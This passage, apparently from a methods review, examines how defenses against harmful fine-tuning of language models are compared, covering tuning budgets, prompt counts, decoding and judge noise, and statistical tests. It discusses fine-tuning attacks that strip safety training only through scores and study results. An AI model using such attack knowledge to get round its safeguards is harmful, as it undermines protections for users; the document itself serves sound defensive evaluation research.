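Hossain and colleagues describe the changes as improvements from tuning, which suggests that the higher values are scores at default settings. Their wording could also mean that the higher values come from the undefended models, in which case each drop would combine the effect of the defense with the effect of tuning it.

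If the higher values are the default scores, the Qwen3-8B result shows how easily tuning could decide a ranking. A new defense that scored 0.30 would beat default Booster by 0.26 but lose to tuned Booster by 0.23. Both margins are far larger than the 7 points in the earlier example, because the effects of different settings don't have to follow a bell curve. Suppose one setting in ten scores 0.07 and the rest score 0.56. A single random trial would then average 0.51, and the best of 16 would average 0.16.

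Tuning often reduced the damage to general ability as well. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned version lost less MMLU-Pro accuracy than the default. Booster's accuracy loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, shrank from 14 to 8 points.

Under the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. Better settings for the weakened attack did not make either defense effective against the strong one. However, Hossain and colleagues did not tune against the strong attack, so settings that resist it better may exist. Their search also allowed Booster only one or two epochs of training, although its developers had used 20. Cooper, Lu and colleagues' warning about search ranges applies here, because a wider search might have found a stronger version of Booster.

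### Tuning the undefended baseline

The undefended baseline can also lose because of poor settings. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, studied how fine-tuning Llama models on harmless, general-purpose datasets such as Dolly and Alpaca can accidentally make them less safe. Without adding a defense or safety data, they cut unsafe responses from 16 percent to about 5 percent by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, and the models stayed as useful. They counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, which is a rough measure, but a drop of two thirds is probably too large to come from the scoring alone.

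A new defense that halves unsafe responses from 16 to 8 percent would still be less safe than a well-tuned baseline at 5 percent. This matters most for methods such as Lisa and AsFT, which restrict how far the weights move during fine-tuning. A lower learning rate also limits this movement, so it may provide part of the same benefit. A fair test would compare the defense with plain fine-tuning at several learning rates and check which is safer at the same accuracy on the customer's task.

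Kwak and colleagues' result applies when a provider or a careful customer controls the training, so researchers should tune the undefended baseline for safety in that case. To test defenses against a deliberate attack on open weights, they should instead train the baseline with the most damaging settings, as in TamperBench's sweeps.

The safety training that comes before the attack also affects the baseline. Entesari and Fazlyab took models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on 5,000 safe answers. This made Qwen-3.5-4B safer, but it raised the harmfulness score from 43.4 to 54.6 on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3 to 78.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method then kept Llama close to 78.6 through the attack, which is better than the undefended model's 91.0 but much worse than the original model's 55.3. Gentler safety training might have given every method a better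 starting point and changed the ranking.

### Trials, computing time and default settings

One objection to equal tuning budgets is that they can disadvantage methods with more settings. As with attack settings, the chance that random trials find a good combination depends on the share of combinations that work, not directly on the number of settings. But more settings can shrink that share. If each setting works in half of its range and all of them have to be right, a quarter of the combinations work for a method with two settings, and 30 trials will almost certainly find one. With 12 settings, only one in 4,096 works, and 30 trials have less than a 1 percent chance. Usually only a few settings matter much, so the true disadvantage is smaller.

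Giving every defense the same number of tuning trials does favor simple methods. But anyone who adopts a complicated defense for a new model has to tune it too, so a comparison meant to guide these users should count that difficulty against it. If the aim is instead to measure how well each method can work at its best, complicated methods should get more trials.

Methods also differ in training time, so giving each the same computing time allows more trials for faster methods, while giving each the same number of trials allows more computing time for slower ones. The PATCHER paper reports how long each method takes to train on the same task. The table below converts these times into the number of versions a team could train in 40 hours, ignoring the time for attacks and scoring. The last column assumes, as before, that scores vary by 4 points across settings.

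| Method | Hours per version | Versions in 40 hours | Expected gain over one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (undefended) | 1.00 | 40 | 8.6 points |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 30 | 8.2 points |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 17 | 7.2 points |
| TAR | 2.50 | 16 | 7.1 points |
| Booster | 3.32 | 12 | 6.5 points |

With 12 trials each, every method would gain 6.5 points. Measuring the budget in hours instead of trials changes the comparison between Vaccine and Booster by only 1.7 points, while Booster would lose 6.5 points if it got a single trial. So whether competing methods get a search matters much more than how the budget is measured. This is less true when only a small share of settings works, because the chance of finding one then depends more on the number of trials.

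Running every method at its default settings takes the least work, and it shows how the defenses perform for the many users who will never tune them. Published defaults are also better than random draws because the developers usually searched for them, even if on another model. But the comparison is fair only if the new method's settings were fixed before its developers saw the test. In many papers, the developers chose the new method's "default" on one of the models and tasks in the main results, while the rivals' defaults come from models that are two years older.

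Lu and colleagues came closer to a fair test on additional models because they kept the strength they had chosen on Llama, although the competing defenses still used settings from older work. A stricter test would fix the settings of all methods first and only then choose a model that none of the developers had used. This would measure how well the default settings transfer, though a method that loses might still win after tuning.

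## How test prompts, decoding and judges add noise

After a defense has been tuned and attacked, the model's weights are fixed, but its harmfulness score still depends on which prompts the test contains, which answers the model happens to give, and how the judge labels those answers.

### The number of prompts

With n randomly chosen prompts and a true harmfulness rate of p, the standard error of the score is √(p · (1 − p)/n). A rate of 20 percent gives these values in percentage points:

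| Prompts | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap between two defenses, each with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

If two equally safe defenses were each tested on 100 prompts, their scores would differ by more than 5.7 points about a third of the time. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety test sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40 of them. They accept that a small set can be enough when the effect is large.

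Evaluators can reduce this error at no cost by giving every defense the same prompts. If the test happens to contain many easily refused requests, all the defenses benefit, and much of the luck cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between them across prompts. Suppose defense A complies with 20 of 100 prompts and defense B with 14. On separate prompts, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be 5.3 points. If the prompts are the same and A also complied with all 14 that B did, it is only 2.4 points. Readers can't calculate this from a table of averages, so authors need to publish the result for each prompt. Pairing also does nothing about differences between training seeds.

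Related prompts have the opposite effect. If a model refuses one request, it will probably refuse a rewording of it too, so the second prompt adds little information. For groups of m prompts with a correlation of c within each group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · c

A test with 20 requests in five wordings each has 100 prompts. If results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured harmfulness rate is three times what it would be with 100 unrelated prompts. At a harmfulness rate of 20 percent, the standard error rises from 4.0 to 6.9 percentage points, which makes the test only as precise as one with 33 unrelated prompts. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. On another such test, it was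 only 10 percent larger. AdvBench probably also has correlated prompts, since Beyer and colleagues describe them as highly repetitive.

Miller estimates that an evaluator needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Miller assumes paired questions, moderately correlated scores and no decoding noise.

### VaccineBooster's two runs

In their ten-prompt test of VaccineBooster, the combination of Vaccine and Booster, Akram and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7. They trained and scored its default configuration twice, once for the main comparison and once for the experiments on its settings:

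| Method | Keyword harm before attack | Keyword harm after attack | Refusals after attack | Moderation score | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster, main run | 24 | 20 | 2 of 10 | 0.315 | 72.0 |
| VaccineBooster, repeat | 32 | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.329 | 81.0 |
| Booster alone | 27 | 19 | 5 of 10 | 0.401 | 82.0 |
| Vaccine alone | 26 | 26 | 3 of 10 | 0.411 | 69.5 |

Resilience is a summary score in which higher is better. Booster alone leads VaccineBooster by 10 points in the main run and by 1 point in the repeat. For the values in this table, the formula is

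(50 − H₁/2) + (25 − (H₁ − H₀)/2) + R/4

where H₀ and H₁ are the keyword harm scores before and after the attack, and R is the percentage of refusals afterwards. Two extra refusals account for five of the nine points between the runs. The other four come from a higher harm score *before* the attack, which makes the attack appear to have done less damage.

The keyword score is unreliable. It adds ten points for each listed word in an answer, so a refusal that contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address" gets 30 points, while a dangerous answer with no listed words gets zero. A successful attack can therefore lower the score by replacing refusals with compliant answers.

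Akram and colleagues retrained the model for the repeat, so the gap between the runs mixes training noise with decoding noise. But decoding noise alone could easily produce a difference of two refusals. If a model refuses each of ten prompts with 30 percent probability, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about two refusals.

The difference between five refusals for Booster alone and two for VaccineBooster could also easily be due to chance. Akram and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test and found that if the seven refusals were distributed at random among the 20 answers, the split between the methods would be at least this uneven 35 percent of the time (p = 0.35). With the repeat's four refusals, p is 1.00. Pairing the prompts would not make the difference significant. Even if Booster alone refused both of the prompts that VaccineBooster refused, the methods would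 differ on only three prompts, and a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25 at best.

Confirming a difference between 50 and 20 percent would take an estimated 40 or so prompts per method, and confirming one between 50 and 40 percent would take several hundred. VaccineBooster's lead on the moderation score looks somewhat better supported, since both of its runs beat both rivals, but each score is an average over only ten answers.

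Akram and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the second run, the test and the flaws in their scoring. They also decline to rank the methods by resilience. Without the second run, readers would have seen a 10-point lead and could not have known how little it meant.

### Different answers to the same prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same harmful prompt differ. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 prompts five times at each of four temperatures. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipping if its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

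| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips involve partial compliance rather than a complete change from refusal to compliance. Across 20 answers per prompt, an average of 24.9 percent of prompts flip. The average falls to 17.8 percent if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4 percent if they count as refusals.

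GPU rounding differences probably cause some of the flips at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6 percent of prompts, compared with 73.4 percent for Llama.

The judge also caused some of the flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. Among prompts where all five answers were identical, the judge's labels differed on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of about 45 flips. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

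The effect on the average score is much smaller. If the answers to 20 percent of prompts were coin flips and the rest never changed, decoding would give the score a standard deviation of 0.8 points on 876 prompts and 2.2 points on 100. But Larsen's models had not been through a fine-tuning attack, and they refused most requests. Their answers were less stable on prompts they complied with more often, so decoding noise is probably larger for a model whose safety training an attack has only partly removed.

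The mix of topics in a test also affects how noisy it is. In Larsen's data, 89 percent of copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test with many copyright prompts will be noisier and largely measure behavior that most people do not associate with dangerous models.

Evaluators can reduce decoding noise by sampling several answers per prompt. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

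(V + S/K)/n

The variance of a measured compliance rate is (V + S/K)/n, where V is the variance between prompts in the probability of compliance, S is the average variance between answers to one prompt, K is the number of answers per prompt and n is the number of prompts. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. For the same number of prompts, four answers per prompt then give half the variance of one answer, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

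Adding new prompts reduces the standard error more than sampling extra answers to the same prompts. In the same example, 1,000 answers give a standard error of 1.6 points if each comes from a different prompt, and 3.2 points if there are ten for each of 100 prompts. An evaluator who treats those ten answers as if they came from different prompts will understate the error.

Greedy decoding is a poor substitute for more data. In a simplified case where the first token decides the answer, it turns every compliance probability below one half into 0 and every higher one into 1. If the probabilities are evenly spread, S, the variance from sampling answers, disappears, but V, the variance between prompts, rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no lower than with one sampled answer. Greedy decoding can also change the average. Here, a model with a 30 percent chance of complying with each harmful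 request would get a perfect safety score. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, and Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic conditions.

Technical details can shift the score too. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got success rates from 71 to 85 percent, depending on which reasonable chat template, numerical precision and token filter they used. Leaving out the system message reduced the rate to 47 percent. These choices affected the search for a jailbreak as well as the final answers, so the effect on a fine-tuning score could be smaller. Using the same setup for every defense in a paper removes much of the problem.

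### Two judges for the same answers

Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The judges agreed on 89.1 percent of the labels, but Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6 percent of the answers as full compliance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3 percent. Counting partial compliance as harmful too raises the rates to 13.0 and 19.6 percent. A stricter judge has little effect on a ranking if it raises every defense's score equally, but the size of the increase often depends on the model being judged.

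TamperBench provides an example with two versions of StrongREJECT. One gives GPT-4o-mini a rubric for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The other is a small model trained to predict the rubric's overall scores. Hossain and colleagues used both to score attacked models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are averages over the malicious attacks, including one for CRL, a defense that groups the model's activations for harmful prompts together:

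| Model | GPT-4o-mini with rubric | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| TAR, released checkpoint | at most 0.62 | 0.41 |

CRL has no effect on harmfulness when scored with the rubric and lowers it by 0.06 when scored with the small model. TAR lowers harmfulness by 0.35 when scored with the small model. Hossain and colleagues use the rubric in their main text, where they instead highlight a 0.12 reduction in the worst-case score. The two figures differ partly because 0.35 is an average and 0.12 is a worst case.

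The attacked TAR models refused 38 percent of requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. Refusals score zero on the rubric, which limits how high TAR's average can be, so the average must have fallen by at least 0.23. Both judges' scores therefore indicate that TAR gives some protection, though they may differ on how much. The higher refusal rate also shows that TAR's low score does not come only from badly written answers.

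### Random errors and bias

A judge can miss harmful answers or raise false alarms on harmless ones. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

h · t + (1 − h) · f

Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, for both defense A and defense B. If the true harmfulness rates are 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B, the judge will score them at 34 and 26 percent on average. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8 points, but B still appears safer.

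If B's style of answer raises the judge's false-alarm rate on B to 0.25, B's expected score becomes 38 percent and A appears better. Adding more prompts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

In *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for language models that accept audio, human annotators labeled 500 answers without knowing which model or defense had produced them. Judged against their labels, the paper's judge raised 43 false alarms and missed only three harmful answers. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. The paper concludes that its judge underestimates the defense's benefit. The one-sided error does not prove this, though it is plausible if the defense produces more of these answers than the undefended model does. If the undefended model produces more of them, the judge overestimates the benefit.

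SDD's fluent but irrelevant answers could cause other errors. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases would count these answers as compliance, although they give the attacker nothing useful. A moderation model that sees only the answer would probably label them harmless. A judge that rewards specific and convincing text could score them high or low, depending on whether it detects that they ignore the request. SDD's rank could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

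This kind of bias can make a small difference appear statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues reexamined a comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated o1 safe on about 87.5 percent of them and Claude on 78.9 percent (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92 and 90 percent (p ≈ 0.38). Compared with the human labels, the judge underrated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

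StrongREJECT's small model was also compared with another popular judge, the HarmBench classifier, on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten jailbreak attacks. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, which fits its stricter definition of success. But the gap between the judges varied by up to 24 points across models and 25 points across attacks, and some of the models whose gaps differed most were versions of the same Mistral model. At least one judge must therefore be biased for or against particular models.

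False alarms also accumulate when evaluators sample many answers to a prompt and count it as broken if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

Using several judges can reveal disagreements, but judges that agree can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to jailbreak attacks. When half of the answers were truly harmful, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. For some types of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. The comparison included only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so accuracy should be higher over a whole test, which also includes obvious refusals that judges handle easily. The comparison also included no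 special defenses, so it cannot show which defenses benefit from these errors.

An evaluator who knows t and f can correct the score by solving the formula for h. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate and allows them to differ between types of output. To compare defenses this way, an evaluator would need to estimate the rates separately for each one, because a shared correction would not remove the bias that arises when the judge's rates differ between defenses.

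Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new defense. If the judge is wrong on about 10 percent of answers, checking 100 for each of two defenses gives a standard error of 4.2 points on the difference between the judge's error rates for the two. This is enough to catch a bias like the one that reversed the ranking of A and B, but not a bias of two or three points, which could still decide a close comparison.

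## How to test whether one defense beats another

Checking answers by hand can reveal a biased judge, but it doesn't remove random error from seeds, prompts and decoding. A fair comparison of two defenses has to account for all three sources of error together.

### One formula for the random error

Suppose an evaluator builds m defended models, attacks each one k times, and scores every attacked model on the same n prompts. The variance of the average score, which is its squared standard error, is approximately

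D²/m + A²/(m·k) + P²/n + R²/(m·k·n)

D and A are again the standard deviations due to the defense seed and the attack seed. P measures how much prompts differ in how often models comply with them. R covers the remaining variation, which comes from a model's unusual reactions to particular prompts, random decoding, and the judge's random errors. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used a similar formula, without the nested attacks, to compare two small game-playing agents.

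The table shows each term for invented but plausible values (D = 2.4, A = 1.5, P = 20 and R = 30 points), which fit a harmfulness score of about 15 percent.

| Design | Defense seeds | Attack seeds | Prompts | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 attack, 1,000 prompts | 5.76 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 3.05 |
| 1 model, 1 attack, 10,000 prompts | 5.76 | 2.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.85 |
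| 1 model, 10 attacks, 1,000 prompts | 5.76 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 2.54 |
| 10 models, 1 attack each, 1,000 prompts | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1.14 |

Using ten times as many prompts lowers the standard error by only 7 percent, because the first two terms do not depend on the number of prompts, n. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would still be 2.83 points. Building ten models shrinks every term except the one for prompts. Most of that term cancels when two defenses are compared on the same prompts.

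More prompts can make a single-run result more misleading. With 1,000 prompts, an evaluator who has one run and counts only the last two terms would report a margin of ±2.2 points, and this interval would contain the method's true average 54 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to ±0.7 points, and the interval would contain the true average only 20 percent of the time.

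*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same problem with the choice of judge. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges' average scores accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17 percent. Adding prompts does not reduce the variance from differences between the judges' averages.

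Repeating an attack on one defended model has a similar limit. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over k correlated runs as

V/k + ρ·V·(k − 1)/k

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs. For repeated attacks on one model, V is D² + A² and ρ is D²/(D² + A²), which gives D² + A²/k, the same as the two seed terms above.

Sharing one hyperparameter search across runs creates the same kind of correlation, because every run depends on that search's result. Repeating the search for each run takes much longer. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs with separate searches took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that shared one search. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs were at best about as precise as two fully independent ones. When every other source of randomness except the search varied too, 100 runs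 were about as precise as 2 to 100 independent ones, depending on the task, with no extra compute.

### Five runs against five

Suppose an evaluator builds and attacks five models with defense X and five with defense Y. The two runs in each row share an attack seed. These are the invented harmfulness scores:

| Run | X | Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
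| 4 | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Y looks safer by 4 points. Welch's test, a version of the t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, divides this gap by its standard error:

t = 4/√(3²/5 + 3²/5) = 4/1.90 ≈ 2.1

With eight degrees of freedom, this gives p ≈ 0.07. If the two defenses were equally safe on average, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the true gap runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points.

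A paired t-test uses the differences in the last column. Pairing reduces the standard error from 1.90 to 1.64 but leaves only four degrees of freedom, so p is still about 0.07. Pairing helps more when the two scores in each row are strongly correlated or when there are more rows.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs per defense is approximately

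2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gap. With s = 3, detecting a gap of 4 points takes 9 runs per defense, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes 36. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

These figures are a little low because the formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test with 9 runs per defense has closer to 76 percent power. A larger problem is that s is usually estimated from a few early runs and can be too low. If the true standard deviation is 4 instead of 3, detecting a 4-point gap takes 16 runs per defense. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of power in reinforcement learning (training by reward), therefore recommends always using more runs than the calculation gives.

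With five runs per defense and a standard deviation of 3 points for each, the chance of detecting a true 4-point gap is slightly under half. Small tests also overestimate the gaps they detect. In this case, only an observed gap above 4.4 points is significant, so if the true gap is 2 points, any significant result will be more than twice the true gap.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

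A permutation test calculates how often randomly relabeling the runs would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The ten scores can form two groups of five in 252 ways, and 24 of these give a gap of at least 4 points, so p is 0.10. The paired version, called a sign-flip test, reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination. Four of the 32 combinations give an average difference of at least 4 points in either direction, so p is 0.125.

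A sign-flip test cannot reach significance with very few pairs, because the smallest possible p-value for k pairs is 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes claiming an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05 and a bootstrap interval excludes zero. With three seeds, no small improvement in Du's experiments met this rule, not even a 1-point gain in news classification for which Welch's test gave p = 0.003. A 60-point improvement would also fail with three seeds, though Du presents the rule's strictness as deliberate caution. Du suggests that five seeds would be enough to detect moderate effects, but the test needs at least six to reach p < 0.05.

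A bootstrap interval has the opposite error and is too narrow. The method draws five differences at random from the observed five, with replacement, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. For X and Y, the middle 95 percent of these averages run from 0.8 to 6.6 points. This interval excludes zero, unlike the one from Welch's test, because a bootstrap of five values underestimates their spread and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. *How Many Random Seeds?* advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

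In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend bootstrap intervals even for small numbers of runs, but they pool results across many tasks. They trained each of five game-playing algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then checked how well smaller samples reproduced the full results. The intervals were about as reliable as intended with ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. Defense papers often have only four or five tasks to pool, so they probably need more runs per task.

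Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This is a bad choice for defenses because it can hide failures. In the earlier comparison of average and worst case, defense B fails in one run out of five, but its interquartile mean over many runs would be 0.10 because the failures would be dropped. They also suggest plotting a curve of the share of runs above each possible score, which suits safety better because the failures remain visible.

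### The probability of winning a fresh run

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing methods by the probability that one beats the other on a fresh run. They estimate it as the share of pairs that the method wins, with a bootstrap interval around it. Their test has two conditions:

- the lower end of the interval must be above 0.5, so that chance alone is an unlikely explanation
- the upper end must be above 0.75, so that the data do not rule out a meaningful advantage.

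Y wins four of the five pairs, so its estimated probability of winning is 0.80. The interval runs from 0.40 to 1.00, so Y fails the first condition. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a win probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 points in mean score.

Simulations based on five machine-learning tasks tested this criterion against common practice. A false alarm means declaring an improvement when the methods are equally good, and a miss means overlooking a meaningful improvement.

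| Practice | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The averages did so badly because the threshold was fixed at the size of a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations, regardless of how many runs were averaged. A t-test would have lowered the threshold as the number of runs grew. The result is therefore evidence against fixed thresholds, and it doesn't show that averages are worse than win probabilities.

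Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that the criterion needs 29 runs per method for an error rate of 5 percent in each direction. With very few runs, the bootstrap interval can be too narrow. If Y had won all five pairs, every bootstrap sample would also contain five wins, and the interval would run from 1.00 to 1.00, even though two equally good defenses produce a 5–0 result for one side or the other in 1 of 16 comparisons on average. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of bootstrap only for probabilities below 0.95.

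The second condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a method with an interval from 0.55 to 0.76 would pass even though its true probability of winning is probably below 0.75. The criterion doesn't account for the size of each win, so a defense that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails completely can still be judged better.

### Scores that are bounded or fall into two groups

Harmfulness scores cannot go below zero, so standard confidence intervals and t-tests can mislead when a model is very safe. Five runs with scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 percent have a mean of 1 percent, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.2 percent. If all five runs score zero, the measured standard deviation is also zero, and a t-test includes no uncertainty about that model's mean.

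The assumptions fail more seriously when a defense holds in some runs and breaks in others, as RepNoise did. Suppose Y behaves like defense B, with scores of about 0.10 in four runs out of five and 0.75 in the fifth, while X scores close to 0.20 in every run. X is safer on average (0.20 against 0.23), but in 33 percent of five-run evaluations, Y never breaks. Welch's test then wrongly favors Y with an extremely small p-value, as does the unpaired permutation test (p = 0.008). A bootstrap interval also favors Y because it resamples only the observed runs, which include no failures. If Y breaks once, its standard deviation rises to 0.29 and Welch's test shows no significant difference.

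Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that the t-test needs normally distributed data when samples are small, but small samples also make departures from normality hard to detect. Testing the scores for normality first therefore does not reliably show whether a t-test is appropriate.

When scores clearly form two groups, evaluators can compare how often each defense breaks. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048 if one defense breaks in four of five runs and the other in none. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. Distinguishing failure rates of 20 and 50 percent with 80 percent power takes about 36 runs per defense.

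Labeling runs as broken or intact wastes data when the scores do not form two groups, because runs near the cutoff can change label by chance. Reveron-Fonseca measured this with 30 seeds for each game-playing agent. Detecting a 10-point gap took 11 seeds per agent for success rates, but 93 for the share of runs that counted as having learned the task. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed saved versions of the better agent with new random choices, 8 of 30 runs switched between counting as having learned the task and not.

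### Comparing many defenses

Comparing every pair of ten defenses takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally safe, testing at the 5 percent level would produce 2.25 false differences on average. Someone who only wants to know whether a new defense beats nine existing ones needs nine tests, and Demšar recommends limiting the comparison in this way.

Holm's method keeps the chance of reporting even one false difference at or below 5 percent. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose a new defense is compared with four others and the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two differences pass and the third fails, although it would have been significant if it were the only test.

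Claims that a defense is better in general, across many tasks, need a different analysis. Demšar's sample size for such a claim is the number of datasets, because more runs on the same datasets say little about how a method will do on others. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two methods as different when their average ranks are at least this far apart:

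q · √(c(c + 1)/(6N))

Here c is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a value from a table (2.728 for five methods).

In the comparison that introduced Booster, which covers five methods and four tasks, Lisa has the best average rank (1.75), followed by Booster (2.00), Vaccine (3.00), RepNoise (3.75) and the undefended model (4.50). Booster has the best average score, so the winner depends on whether one averages scores or ranks. Two methods must differ by 3.05 average ranks for the difference to be significant, and the largest difference, between Lisa and the undefended model, is 2.75. Four tasks are therefore too few for this test to separate any of the methods, even though some of the gaps are large. With five methods, detecting a difference of one average rank would take at least 38 tasks.

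The Nemenyi test is conservative, and *MARS* (2026) notes that it often misses real differences when there are few datasets. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, describe more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of methods, and *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) replaces the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranked sizes of the differences between two methods, but with four tasks its smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so a better test cannot make up for having so few tasks.

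Researchers with only three to five tasks can make a narrower claim by comparing the defenses on each task separately over several seeds, correcting for the number of tests, and reporting on which tasks the new defense is safer. Bouthillier and colleagues mention a stricter version for small numbers of datasets, which accepts a method only if it improves on all of them.

### How uncertain a rank is

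Selecting the best score favors lucky defenses as well as lucky settings. If ten equally safe defenses each have five runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best (lowest) average will be about 2.1 points below the true value and about 4.1 points below the worst average, the same gap as between X and Y.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a snapshot of 173 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2 percent. The researchers estimate that choosing the highest score inflated it by 0.9 points. When they resampled the tasks, they found that each of the two leading models had only about a 30 percent chance of ranking first, and they could not clearly separate the top 13.

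Ordinary bootstrap resampling works poorly for ranks when methods are equally good. One method leads in the original data by luck, and the resamples reproduce that lead as if it were real. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time without ties, but only 66 percent with them. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing smaller samples, about 270 of the 500 tasks, which makes the noise larger relative to accidental leads. They then rescale the estimated inflation to the full number of tasks.

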